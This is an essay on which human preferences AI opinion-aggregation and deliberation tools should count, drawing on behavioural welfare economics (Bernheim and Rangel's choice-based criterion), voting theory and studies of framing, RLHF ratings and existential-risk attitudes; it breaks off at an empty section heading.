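# Which Refined Preferences AI Systems Should Aggregate When Humanity Deliberates About Its Future

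## Choices, preferences and collective decisions

Collective decisions usually start from something people say or do, such as voting, answering a poll or clicking on one of two options. These are imperfect evidence of what people want. An answer can shift with the wording of the question, rest on a false belief, or express a wish to see someone else harmed. A *refined preference* is one that someone has tested, for example by checking whether the person would still hold it if the question were worded differently or they had better information. Economists and moral philosophers developed most of these tests for other purposes, chiefly to judge public policy. The tests now matter to designers of software that gathers the views of large groups, sometimes on questions as broad as the future of humanity, and reports a collective view. These designers must decide which stated preferences to accept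 as they are, which to correct and which to leave out.

Human extinction is a good test case. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Participants were also asked which difference is bigger, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third, a question that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. People who think mainly of the deaths will pick the first difference, while those who think mainly of the lost future will pick the second, and so judge extinction uniquely bad. Only 23% of the control group picked the second, compared with 50% of a group that also read a short text asking them to consider the long-term consequences.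 In an American sample, the same text raised the figure from 19% to 39%.

Schubert and colleagues assigned different people to the two groups at random, so the added text is by far the most likely cause of the gap. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the percentages cover only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, a slightly smaller share of the prompted group.) A tool that had to tell a government whether the British public thinks extinction uniquely bad would report "no" by about three to one if it used the unprompted group, and a public split about evenly if it used the prompted one. Schubert and colleagues conclude that unprompted people neglect the long-term consequences, which would make the prompted answer the better one. That reading is reasonable, but the added text drew attention to only one of the two considerations. A text that emphasised the deaths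 might have moved people the other way, so the tool's designers cannot decide which answer to report from the percentages alone.

### What a choice is evidence of

A *choice* is a person's act of picking one of the options open to them on some occasion. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Only choices can be observed directly, so for well over half a century economists have mostly relied on *revealed preference*, inferring from people's choices what they want and what is good for them.

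*Discounting Human Lives*, by Maureen Cropper and Paul Portney (Resources for the Future, 1992), describes a survey in which researchers inferred how people value future lives from their choices. Interviewers telephoned about 2,600 American households and asked respondents to choose between two pollution programmes of equal cost, one saving lives now and the other saving lives some years ahead. The researchers varied the numbers to find the point at which half the respondents would pick each programme. That point was 6 lives in 25 years, or 44 lives in 100 years, for every life saved today. The researchers derived these ratios from the choices, so no respondent had to say that a life a century from now is worth a forty-fourth of a present one. The reasons people gave fit that valuation rather badly. About a third said that technological progress would make lives easier to save in the future.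 Someone who believes that may value future lives in full but doubt that saving them depends on the second programme.

The form of the question also affects the answer. In *How to measure discount rates?*, Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues asked participants to imagine a city that could pay each citizen a $300 rebate now or a different sum later. Some participants chose between pairs of sums, while others filled in the later sum they considered equal to $300 today. By the paper's formula, the median answer of those who filled in a sum implies that $300 now is worth as much as about $520 in a year. For those who chose between pairs, the equivalent was about $780 under one procedure and $1,065 under another. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, the same people answered both kinds of question, and choosing again made them look less patient than filling in a number.

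Hardisty and colleagues propose judging the methods by how well they predict what people do when the consequences are real, such as whether they smoke. By that standard, choosing is the better method. The proposal is sensible for rebates but much less helpful for the extinction question, where there is no later behaviour to check the answer against.

Why defer to choices at all? The economist Douglas Bernheim, writing in 2016, put the assumptions of standard welfare economics into three premises:

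1. "Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being."
2. "Our judgments are governed by coherent, stable preferences."
3. "Our preferences guide our choices: when we choose, we seek to benefit ourselves."

Together, the three premises let an economist replace a hard question with an easier one. In Bernheim's example, a policy will lead a woman called Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. One could argue for a long time about whether she is better off, but given the premises, the economist need only find out whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich, which is a question of fact.

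Bernheim gives two reasons for the premise that each person is the best judge of their own life. Their view takes priority because the life is theirs, and only they have access to how things feel to them. He accepts this premise, but thinks a judgment based on a misunderstanding of the options deserves less deference. He rejects the premise that people have coherent, stable preferences. In his view, people weigh the many aspects of their experience only when they need to give an answer, and the weights may depend on the setting.

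Both grounds for deference concern a person's own life, and they carry over poorly to questions about humanity's future. The lives of people in 2500 are not Norma's own, and she has no private access to how those lives will feel. If her opinion about them should count, it must be for another reason, perhaps because she is a citizen with an equal say or because her moral judgment deserves a hearing. Real answers tend to mix personal concerns with moral judgments. In the national part of the life-saving survey, 40% of respondents said they had considered the effects on themselves or their families. A tool will misread some of these answers if it treats them all as statements about welfare or all as moral judgments.

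### Turning many rankings into one

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or decision. Under majority voting, the most familiar rule, whichever of two options has more supporters wins. With three or more options, one can hold a vote on every pair. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives an example from a survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States. Mandatory safety standards for advanced AI beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. The collective ranking is therefore standards first, the ban second and no regulation third.

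The same survey illustrates the difference between changing a question's wording and changing its options. A *frame* is a feature of the presentation, such as wording, order or a default, that can sway a choice without being part of what people choose. In the survey, 57% of voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, but support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. This drop could occur without any framing effect, because a consistent voter who likes regulated centres best and unregulated ones least will back the ban in the first case and oppose it in the second. The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ran from 59% to 78% across eight "framings", but these items concern different policies, so the spread mixes the effect of wording with real differences between the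 proposals.

Majorities do not always line up so neatly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another.

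The Schulze method is one way out. Markus Schulze defines it in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) by means of paths, that is, chains of head-to-head comparisons leading from one option to another. A path is as strong as its weakest link. To compare two options, one finds the strongest path in each direction, and the option with the stronger path ranks higher. Applied to the 23 ballots, with each link measured by the votes on the winning side, the method gives this:

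| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | B to C to A: 13 | A to B: 12 | B |
| B and C | B to C: 13 | C to A to B: 12 | B |
| C and A | C to A: 15 | A to B to C: 12 | C |

B comes first even though A beats it head to head, because the indirect case for B over A is stronger than the direct case for A over B. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) includes a proof that an option that beats every other head to head is always the only Schulze winner. In the AI survey, Schulze and plain majority voting would therefore agree on standards.

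Conitzer and colleagues show that other reasonable voting rules produce different winners from the 23 ballots. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, puts A on top, while the Borda count, which awards points by position, puts C on top. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can meet four conditions at once: it always yields a consistent collective ranking, it ranks one option above another whenever every voter does, it ranks each pair solely by how voters rank that pair, and it makes no single voter a dictator.

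The choice of voting rule therefore matters, and it has a large literature, but each of these rules is a function from ballots to a result. If two groups submit identical ballots, one after a month of study and the other after reading a misleading leaflet, the rule returns the same result for both. Suppose that two of the nine voters who ranked B, C, A put B ahead of C only because B came first on the page, and would swap the two if the order changed. With the swap, C beats B by 12 to 11 and still beats A by 15 to 8, so C becomes the Schulze winner. The Schulze method provides no way to decide which version of those two ballots should count.

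Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make the same complaint about how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare or score a model's answers, and the model is then trained towards what they liked. The paper argues that one should ask whether the ratings are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. Some raters have no view and answer only because the task requires it. Some form a view on the spot. Others interpret the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the verdicts depend on which raters are included, but not that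 the new verdicts are better.

Some aggregation rules allow for error by giving less weight to outliers or uncertain ballots. This helps with noise, but someone must first decide, independently of the rule, what counts as an error and how likely each kind is.

### Four questions

Anyone who reports what a group wants therefore has to answer four questions, and it pays to keep them apart:

- Whose preferences count?
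- Which of a person's preferences count?
- How may anyone correct them?
- How should a rule combine them?

All of these questions arise in the extinction case. Without any prompt, 37% of a sample of Oxford students judged extinction uniquely bad, against 23% of the British public, so the result depends on who is asked. Designers must also decide whether to record the prompted or the unprompted answer, and a cautious designer might record only choices that hold under both wordings. If the prompted answer is better, they must decide whether a tool may show everybody the prompt, or even skip that step and estimate what people would have said after reading it. Finally, someone has to choose a rule for combining the answers.

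It is easy to confuse these questions in practice. Removing inconsistent raters is meant to filter out untrustworthy answers, but it also takes away those people's say, and if inconsistency is more common in one group, that group loses influence. Conitzer and colleagues ask similar questions about AI training. They focus on who gives feedback and how to combine it, though they also ask whether to correct it for behavioural effects. What follows is mainly about which of a person's preferences count and how they may be corrected.

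### Deliberation with an AI mediator

In AI-mediated deliberation, people write down their opinions on a question, and an AI mediator reads them and drafts statements meant to win their agreement. Its appeal is that it could let many more people deliberate together. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) starts from the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which holds that mass participation, equal voice and careful discussion are hard to achieve together. Experiments with Google DeepMind's mediator, the Habermas Machine, used groups of up to five, but the paper sketches how 1,000 residents might deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the mediator then seeking agreement among clusters of tables. To choose which draft to show a group, the machine predicts how each member would rank the candidates and combines the predicted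 rankings, for instance by the Schulze method. The rule's inputs at that stage are therefore a model's estimates of what people prefer, based on a short text each person wrote in answer to one wording of one question. At a table of five, a member whom the system has misread can say so, and the others will probably notice. Among a thousand, hardly anyone can check how the system read the rest. If it makes the same kind of error each time, say by treating hasty answers as settled views or by silently making confused opinions more coherent, adding participants will not average out the errors, and the result will be a collective view that few of them hold.

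## Choices that hold across every way of putting the question

When people's answers change with the wording of a question, a cautious evaluator can rely on the comparisons that come out the same under every wording and leave the others open. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) formalizes this idea. Bernheim and Rangel developed the theory for economic policy, but it applies to anything people can choose between, including proposals for humanity's future.

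Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices give guidance because they are choices, whether or not a stable preference lies behind them. Many behavioural economists instead treat a choice as an imperfect sign of a "true" preference and try to infer that preference from it. Bernheim and Rangel's theory requires only a record, or a good prediction, of what a person would choose in different circumstances. That makes it attractive to anyone who doubts that people have settled views about the year 2500.

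### From choice situations to P*

The basic unit is a *choice situation*, which Bernheim and Rangel write as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options open to the person, given the information they have. The frame, d, which they call the "ancillary condition", is something such as the moment of choice, the default, or a number that someone mentioned beforehand. A *choice correspondence*, C, lists what the person is willing to pick in each situation. C(X, d) can contain several options if the person would be content with any of them.

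The evaluator also has to decide which situations to use as guidance about the person's good. These are the *welfare-relevant choices*, and they form the set G. G can contain every situation the theory covers, or the evaluator can leave some out, such as those that confuse or manipulate people. Bernheim and Rangel assume that every finite set of options appears in G with at least one frame, and that the person always picks something.

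They can then define the *unambiguous choice relation*, P*:

> x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y.

Under P*, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They don't have to choose x, and may pick a third option every time. But if they are willing to choose y in even one situation where x is available, x does not rank above y. For someone whose choices are fully consistent, P* is the same as revealed preference in standard economics.

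Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, built a parallel model independently. They write a situation as a set A and a frame f, such as the order of candidates on a ballot or a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. Their ranking looks only at pairs: x stands above y if the person picks x from {x, y} in every frame. P* also takes account of larger sets, and a small example from Bernheim and Rangel shows why that matters. It has no frames at all, just one person who chooses like this:

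| Options open | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, b | a |
| b, c | b |
| a, c | c |
| a, b, c | a |

P* ranks a above b because the person never chooses b when a is available, and b above c because the person never chooses c when b is available. It leaves a and c unranked, since the person chooses c from the pair but a from the full set. This ranking is odd, because a beats b and b beats c, yet a does not beat c, but a is still the only best option in the full set. A ranking based on pairs alone would put a above b, b above c and c above a, so no option would be best.

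### Why P* never cycles or overrules a choice

Majority voting produced such a circle among the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example, but P* cannot produce one. Suppose P* ranked each option in a chain above the next, and the last above the first. In a set containing all of these options, each one has another ranked above it, so by the definition of P* the person picks none of them. This contradicts the assumption that the person always picks something.

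The proof works only if that one large set is among the welfare-relevant situations. Without the last row of the table, P* is circular too. Software that shows people two options at a time never collects that row, so it has to ask for it separately or predict it. Salant and Rubinstein, who use pairs, rule out circles by imposing further conditions on behaviour, including that the person follows a fixed ordering within each frame.

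Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks as many pairs as any criterion can without overruling a choice. A criterion overrules a choice if it implies that the person could have chosen something better in a situation that the evaluator agreed to count. A criterion that ranks nothing never overrules a choice, but it is useless. If another criterion ranks x above y and P* does not, then G must contain a situation in which the person was willing to choose y when x was available, and the other criterion overrules that choice.

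Bernheim later drew the stronger conclusion that P* is the only acceptable criterion. He requires that a criterion have no cycles, that it rank x above y whenever the person never chooses y when x is available, and that it never overrule a counted choice. The second requirement means the criterion must include every ranking in P*, and the third means it can include no others. The first requirement then follows from the other two.

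The proofs are sound, but the ban on overruling is open to dispute because it gives every choice in G the same standing. One of Salant and Rubinstein's examples is a person who needs time to take in each option and picks the best of those they can consider before a deadline. Suppose the better of two options is also more complicated. The person picks the simple one in a hurry and the complicated one when there is time. P* leaves the two unranked, although the conflict comes entirely from the time pressure. An evaluator who wants to side with the unhurried choice has to remove the hurried one from G, and needs a reason from outside P* to do so. Salant and Rubinstein's more basic reservation is that choice and well-being are in principle independent concepts, so inferring one from the other requires a strong assumption.

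### What a partial ranking can settle

Applied to money, P* often yields a range. Bernheim describes someone who is willing to accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame. Their choices show only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. That can be enough to decide whether to provide the object. Providing it is worthwhile if it costs $2 and not if it costs $6, but the range doesn't settle the matter if the cost is between $3 and $5.

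The range can be much wider. In Hardisty and colleagues' rebate experiment, the medians ran from about $520 to $1,065. Someone whose own answers covered that range would unambiguously prefer $1,100 in a year to $300 now, and $300 now to $500 in a year. P* would not rank $300 now against a sum within that range paid in a year.

Bernheim and Rangel also discuss a shopper, loosely based on a well-known jam experiment. The shopper takes strawberry jam when the options are strawberry, any one other flavour, or nothing, but takes nothing when offered thirty flavours. One could argue that nothing is the best outcome, because the shopper chose it from the widest range, or that strawberry is, because the shopper picks it whenever the decision is manageable. P* leaves strawberry and nothing unranked, so both judgments remain possible. It ranks strawberry above each of the other flavours, because on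 these facts the shopper never takes another flavour when strawberry is available.

P* is harder to apply to the extinction question because a tool would need each person's answer both with and without the text about long-term consequences, and Schubert and colleagues gave the two versions to different people. If the text never moves anyone away from judging extinction uniquely bad, the British figures imply that 23% of people would make that judgment either way, 50% would reject it either way, and 27% would make it only with the text. Without that assumption, the share who would make the judgment either way could be anything from zero to 23%. A tool that counted only answers that hold under both versions would report that at most 50% of the public firmly rejects the judgment, at most 23% firmly accepts it, and at least 27% gives an answer that depends on the version. That seems a fairer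 description of British opinion than either group's result alone, though it would be less useful to a government that wanted a verdict.

P* also means something different when applied to a judgment about extinction. Bernheim and Rangel offer it as a criterion of what is better for the person choosing, but here it can only identify what the person thinks however the question is worded.

### Where the option ends and the frame begins

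All of this depends on which features of a choice go into X and which go into d. In principle, every feature could count as part of the option, so that a diner would choose "soup, listed first, at noon" rather than soup. Then no two choices could conflict, because each option would occur in only one situation, but for the same reason no choice would offer any guidance about another.

Bernheim and Rangel distinguish options from frames by imagining that a planner makes the decision for the person. A feature can belong to the option if it stays the same when the planner takes over, but it belongs to the frame if it changes because someone else is choosing. A planner who has to give someone a red car or a green one can sensibly ask which the person would pick, since the colour means the same whoever chooses.

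Bernheim's later example, in which a man named Norman orders lunch a week ahead, is less clear-cut. Norman may choose differently at 1 pm, when he has just eaten, than at 4 pm, when he is hungry. His hunger at the meal itself is part of the option, because it will affect how much he enjoys the food no matter who ordered it. His hunger when ordering is part of the frame, because it no longer matters once a planner orders for him.

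The same test applies to people who change their minds as the moment approaches. Suppose someone decides on Monday to have fruit on Tuesday, and on Tuesday would rather have cake. Defining the options as "cake chosen by this person on Monday" and "cake chosen by this person on Tuesday" would remove the conflict, but a planner can supply only cake chosen by the planner, and the person has never had a choice involving that. To learn anything from the person's choices, the planner has to treat the day as a frame. Some will say that Monday's choice is the better guide because the person was not yet tempted. Others will say that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and that Monday's choice was too intellectual. Bernheim and Rangel think that choices alone cannot resolve this, so they count both and leave cake and fruit unranked.

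The delegation test is a good practical rule because a planner could not otherwise learn from choices. But this does not show that people are indifferent to the features the test sets aside, and sometimes they do care about them. Residents may value a park partly because they voted for it, and they would lose that value if an official picked the same park, or if software picked it by predicting their votes. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* makes a general objection to both Bernheim and Rangel's model and Salant and Rubinstein's, arguing that frames matter for welfare even though the person has no control over them at the moment of choice.

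Salant and Rubinstein themselves warn against applying their model too freely. Suppose a matchmaker will introduce a woman f to one man from a set A. Formally, f could be treated as a frame, but the best match depends on who she is. They therefore limit the term "frame" to information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, and someone has to judge what is irrelevant. *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) formally defines a frame as a feature that never changes what the person should choose. This definition is clearer, but it assumes there is a fact about what the person should choose, and Bernheim and Rangel designed their theory to avoid that assumption.

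The text in the extinction study is a borderline case between information and framing. If it gave participants facts they lacked, the two groups were choosing on different information, so different answers would not be inconsistent. If it only directed their attention to something they already knew, it was a frame. The text was an instruction to consider the long-term consequences, which seems more like a frame, but a designer could reasonably disagree. Bernheim and Rangel reply that their method works wherever the evaluator draws the line and shows exactly where two evaluators disagree, and I think they are right.

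### Asking people which of their choices should count

Bernheim and Rangel argue that when a person's choices conflict, asking which one the person stands by cannot settle the matter. They call this a meta-choice, a choice between choices.

In the cake example, the person would have to decide on Monday or earlier, at a distance from the cake, whether Monday's choice or Tuesday's should prevail. But the dispute is about whether distance improves judgment, so a decision made at a distance cannot resolve it.

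Any meta-choice is itself a choice situation, with its own options and frame. Adding it to G does not remove the original conflict and can never add a ranking to P*. To get a more complete ranking, the evaluator must also delete the choice that lost, which gives the meta-choice a higher status than the choices it was about. If another choice is supposed to justify that status, the person has to choose between the meta-choice and the deleted choice, and the same question then arises about that decision, with no natural place to stop. These choices may also form a cycle, or each level may contradict the one below.

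A survey tool would have the same problem if it showed participants their prompted and unprompted answers to the extinction question and asked which they preferred. The follow-up question also has a particular wording and comes at a particular moment, perhaps just after the participant has read about the long-term future. Someone who has seen both versions of a question may understand it better than someone who has seen only one, which is a good reason to trust the later answer. But an evaluator who relies on this reason is trusting the answer because of the participant's understanding, not merely because the participant chose it.

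### How much survives when conflicts multiply

Adding a situation to G can remove rankings from P* but never add any. Bernheim and Rangel accept that P* may become extremely coarse when conflicts are severe, and they warn that a theory covering all conceivable situations could make choice nearly useless as a guide. Anyone who tests a question in more wordings should therefore expect fewer firm results.

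Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, shows how severe this problem can be in an economy with many people. He uses a relation similar to P* that ranks x above y if a person sometimes picks x and not y but never y and not x. Even slight disagreement between frames can then mean that no allocation of goods is better than another for someone and worse for no one. A small economic distortion would then call for no response. Naik and Reck similarly describe the Bernheim–Rangel criterion as uninformative for a wide range of policy problems.

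Against this, Bernheim cites a case where the ambiguity turned out to be small. American employers can set a default contribution rate for a workplace pension, and many employees stay with whatever rate they are given. They behave as if changing it were a huge burden, though according to most explanations the burden would look tiny in other frames. Bernheim and his co-authors found that which frame counts makes surprisingly little difference to which default is best. This is because only employees who change the rate bear the burden of doing so, and for most of them it is small in any frame.

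Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* approaches the standard ranking as inconsistencies shrink, so slight sensitivity to wording is a minor concern. The problem is large effects, such as that of the added text in the extinction study.

### Keeping only the choices that cohere

One way to recover some rankings is to look for groups of choices that are consistent with each other and drop the rest. Bernheim and Rangel call this *refinement by coherence*, and they illustrate it with a standard model of impatience. A person judges a plan today by the formula

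U = u(today) + β × [δ × u(tomorrow) + δ² × u(the day after) + …]

Here u is the value of what the person consumes on a given day, δ is an ordinary daily discount, and β, a number below one, is an extra discount on everything not immediate. This extra discount makes people change their minds when a reward comes close.

Suppose first that every situation counts, including those where the person decides step by step. Bernheim and Rangel prove that plan A then ranks above plan B only if A's value, discounted by both β and δ for every day of waiting, exceeds B's value under the formula above. Take two plans that each deliver a single reward in 30 days, and let β be 0.95. A's reward must be worth about 4.4 times as much as B's for P* to rank A higher. If the rewards are a year away, the required ratio exceeds 100 million. The person would take the bigger reward on any day if those were the only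 two options, but G also contains long sequences of decisions with temptations along the way. Someone who foresees giving in to one of them, and so never reaching the bigger reward, may lock in the smaller one now.

Refinement by coherence removes decisions made step by step and keeps those the person makes all at once, with full commitment, on a single day. Choices made on any one day are consistent with each other, even if Monday's conflict with Tuesday's. After this change, P* ranks the bigger reward higher, however small the difference. For anyone dividing a budget over time, the best plan is now the one with the highest U on the first day.

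On day ten nobody can choose what to consume on day three, so no choice reveals how a person on day ten would trade consumption on one day against consumption on the other. Bernheim and Rangel allow for every possible attitude to the past, and the first day's choices prevail because it is the only day with no past to be uncertain about. The refinement therefore does not show that early judgments are wiser.

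*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a reason to resist that result. It considers a person with no extra discount (β = 1) who values two plans equally in the first period, prefers one of them in the second, and is indifferent from then on. The preferred plan is better from one point of view and worse from none, so it seems better overall, yet the two plans tie by the first period's standard. This conflict could not arise if the plans had identical first periods, so the example works only if one can say how the person in the second period regards the first. Bernheim and Rangel think choices cannot reveal this.

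A more serious weakness is that coherence depends on how the evaluator groups the choices. Any single choice is coherent on its own, and Bernheim and Rangel admit they have no general rule for when a group is too narrow. For impatience, the days provide natural groups. For the extinction question, the prompted and unprompted answers could each be coherent as a group, and the refinement would then give no reason to prefer either.

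Two further refinements have problems. An evaluator could keep only simple choices between two options, but this gives up the guarantee against cycles. The evaluator could instead go with whatever the person chooses most often, but that requires a way of counting frames, and anyone can add more frames. If a tool asks a question in twenty wordings and reports the most common answer, the result depends on who wrote the wordings. A rare wording may also be the only one that people understand properly.

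Naik and Reck instead propose that the evaluator estimate how likely each frame is to reveal what the person should choose, and average the results using those estimates as weights. If no single set of weights is defensible, the evaluator judges each policy by the least favourable of the plausible sets. This fills the gaps that P* leaves, but the weights are the evaluator's own judgment, and using them can mean overruling some of the person's choices.

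Naik and Reck recount an objection by Masatlioglu and colleagues that limited attention can make P* rank a worse option above a better one. Whenever both options are available, a person may notice only the worse one and so choose it every time despite preferring the other, which leaves no conflict in their choices to alert the evaluator. A good proposal that always appears on the last page of a long consultation could lose in this way. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that, for choices between two options, an economist with a model of how prices direct attention can use price changes to work out what is better for the buyer. Bernheim and Rangel would delete choices in which the person misperceived the options, but an evaluator would then have to find out what the person noticed, and a record of choices does not contain that information.

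## When a choice counts as a mistake

Few people would object to setting aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding, but it is hard to say which ones do. Many economists call a choice mistaken if it goes against the person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistaken. Bernheim points out that this is circular. If a man never orders salad, an analyst could say that he dislikes it, or that he prefers it but orders other things out of habit. His orders fit either explanation.

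Bernheim's way out is to define a mistake by what the person understood. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

- The person had a picture of the options, or of what would follow from them, that conflicts with information they had.
- The person would pick a different one of the same options in a situation where they understood them correctly.

Neither condition mentions true preferences. An analyst can check them by finding out what the person believed and what they choose once they understand.

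Bernheim and Rangel's favourite example is the American visitor to Britain who looks left, sees an empty road and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. Nobody thinks the visitor wanted to be hit, but it is hard to say why the step was a mistake. Calling it obviously stupid gives us no standard for judging other cases, and relying on regret favours the later point of view over the earlier one without giving a reason. On Bernheim's definition, the step is a mistake because the visitor thought the road was clear, or wasn't thinking about traffic at all, and would have waited on the kerb after looking both ways. The visitor already knew that British traffic comes from the right. So a person can know all the relevant facts and still misunderstand a choice, because one of those facts did not come to mind when it was needed.

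### Judgments about ends and judgments about means

Bernheim uses an example to show how a choice can go wrong. Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but she now wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow one. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she takes the yellow box and ends up with her least favourite fruit.

A *direct judgment* is about outcomes a person cares about for their own sake (here, the fruits). An *indirect judgment* is about things that lead to those outcomes, such as the boxes. Norma's indirect judgment is wrong but her direct judgment is fine, so someone choosing for her should take the red box. If she had preferred pears to apples, the yellow box would have been the right choice made for the wrong reason, so a misunderstanding alone does not make a choice a mistake.

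Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) note in *Behavioral Public Economics* that economists and philosophers describe such cases differently. If a man picks a sour apple over a pear because he thinks the apple is sweet, some philosophers say he prefers the sour apple. Economists say he prefers sweet apples to pears and has a false belief about this one. The economists' description is more useful to anyone collecting opinions on policy, because it separates the part of an answer that facts can correct from the part they can't. In the American survey about saving lives now or later, some respondents expected technology to make future lives easier to save. If that was why they chose the present programme, they made an indirect judgment, and one can ask whether the belief is true. A respondent who thought that lives a century away matter less made a direct judgment.

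Bernheim would defer to direct judgments and to correctly informed indirect ones. He admits that which judgments count as direct can depend on what a person ultimately wants. If Norma ultimately wants a pleasant state of mind, the fruit is only a means to it, and she can be wrong about how much she will enjoy a pear. He answers that she has eaten all three fruits often enough to know what each is like, so her choice among open boxes accurately reflects her direct judgment. That assumption is harmless for fruit, but few people have comparable experience of the options in a debate about humanity's future.

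Correcting people's mistakes also assumes that what they actually get matters, not only what they think they get. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine that the government taxes a man $100 to help flood victims. He would gladly give the money, but he never hears of the flood and assumes that the government wasted it. The tax makes him worse off if his welfare consists of how he feels, but better off if it consists of getting what he wants. They find neither answer entirely satisfactory. Today's participants will never learn how the year 2500 turned out, so correcting their beliefs about it can't improve how they later experience that world. Correcting those beliefs makes sense only if it matters whether the participants' wishes come true.

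### What makes a choice suspect

An analyst can rarely observe a misunderstanding directly, but several kinds of evidence can suggest that a choice rests on one. The most direct evidence comes from asking factual questions. An analyst can ask Norma what the boxes contain before she chooses, or test whether someone understands compound interest before they choose an investment. The analyst can count Norma's choice as a mistake without reconstructing the whole error, as long as they know that she has forgotten the pears and would have taken the red box had she remembered them.

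People's comments after a choice help identify mistakes if the comments are about what they believed when they chose. "I forgot there were pears in this box" is evidence of a misunderstanding. "I would have been happier with apples" might also be evidence of one, but it might express a change of mind.

Research on attention and memory can cast doubt on a whole class of choices. If eye-tracking showed that people skip the lower items on a list, and they could not recall those items later, we would have good reason to distrust choices from long lists. Complexity is weaker evidence of a mistake. When people respond differently to a plain and a complicated description of the same option, the complicated one is more likely to have caused an error, but the two descriptions might instead have drawn attention to different things people care about.

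Bernheim makes this objection to a well-known study of sales tax by Chetty, Looney and Kroft. Shoppers bought less when price tags included the tax than when it was added at the till, and the researchers treated the choices made with tax-inclusive tags as the correct ones. But they also surveyed shoppers leaving the store and found that they knew about the tax. Shoppers may have forgotten it at the shelf, or the new tags may have made them think about handing money to the government and so changed how they weighed the purchase. Bernheim concludes that the researchers asserted a misunderstanding without proving there was one.

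The extinction experiment has the same gap. The participants who saw no text about long-term consequences may not have thought of the lost future. If so, they resemble the visitor who forgets which way to look, and those who would answer differently with it in mind made a mistake. If they did think of it but gave it little weight, the text changed how much weight people gave it, and neither answer is a mistake. To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask people right after they answer what they thought each outcome would destroy, then repeat the original question to them with the missing consequences filled in.

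### Calculating with and without the suspect choices

Since such evidence is often incomplete, Bernheim recommends working out provisional results under different views of which choices deserve deference. In one of his examples, Norma has just taken a physics test and will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes. She remembers passing 70% of her past science tests, but she actually passed 90%. After a reminder, she will pay up to $80.

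If both answers count, P* only narrows the security's value to her to between $60 and $80. If the analyst drops the answer she gave with a faulty memory, it is worth $80. On either view, she should buy at $50 and refuse at $90. At $70, whether she should buy depends on whether the lower figure counts. Bernheim would exclude it, and he calculates that her under-confidence costs her $10 if she turns the security down at that price. If the analyst reports both calculations, a sceptical reader can see what the exclusion changes.

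In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) examined how well comprehension tests work by having 999 American adults choose between "bags" of coloured tickets. In some tasks the bags were ordinary gambles. In others, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, so one bag was objectively better, though participants sometimes had to work out the amount from a formula. Before each choice, about two-thirds of the participants filled in a table giving the chance of drawing each colour and what it paid.

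In the tasks with a right answer, people who completed the table correctly chose the better bag 97% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made an error. A misunderstanding is therefore a serious warning sign, though most choices that followed one were still right. People who passed this comprehension test also made about a quarter of the wrong choices. Bernheim and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't trust their own sums, since they tended to avoid the option that needed calculating.

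The gambles are a good example of a sensitivity check. When one option was a sure sum, participants took it 74% of the time, more often than someone who cared only about the average payout would. Among those who filled in the table correctly, the figure was almost the same, at 75%, so misunderstanding the tickets doesn't explain their caution.

A simpler filter would be to ask people how confident they are and give less weight to those who are unsure. Bernheim and colleagues also tried this, with the participants who filled in their tables only after making all their choices. Those who rated their confidence below 50 out of 100 took the safer option 43% of the time, compared with 78% for everyone else. This does not necessarily mean that the less cautious choices were mistakes. In a follow-up experiment with 600 new participants, many gave other reasons for their low confidence, such as that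 a gamble might turn out badly however well they had chosen. Thoughtful people have good reason to be unsure about a question like extinction, so this filter would give more influence to dogmatic people.

Bernheim and colleagues also argue that wrongly discarding a sound choice is worse than missing a faulty one, because analysts can use several tests to catch mistakes that one test misses, and because judging a choice to be a mistake can justify overruling people. This is also a good rule for opinion-gathering tools, and a reason to ask a confused participant again instead of deleting the answer, which would remove the person's say along with the error.

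### Letting people correct themselves

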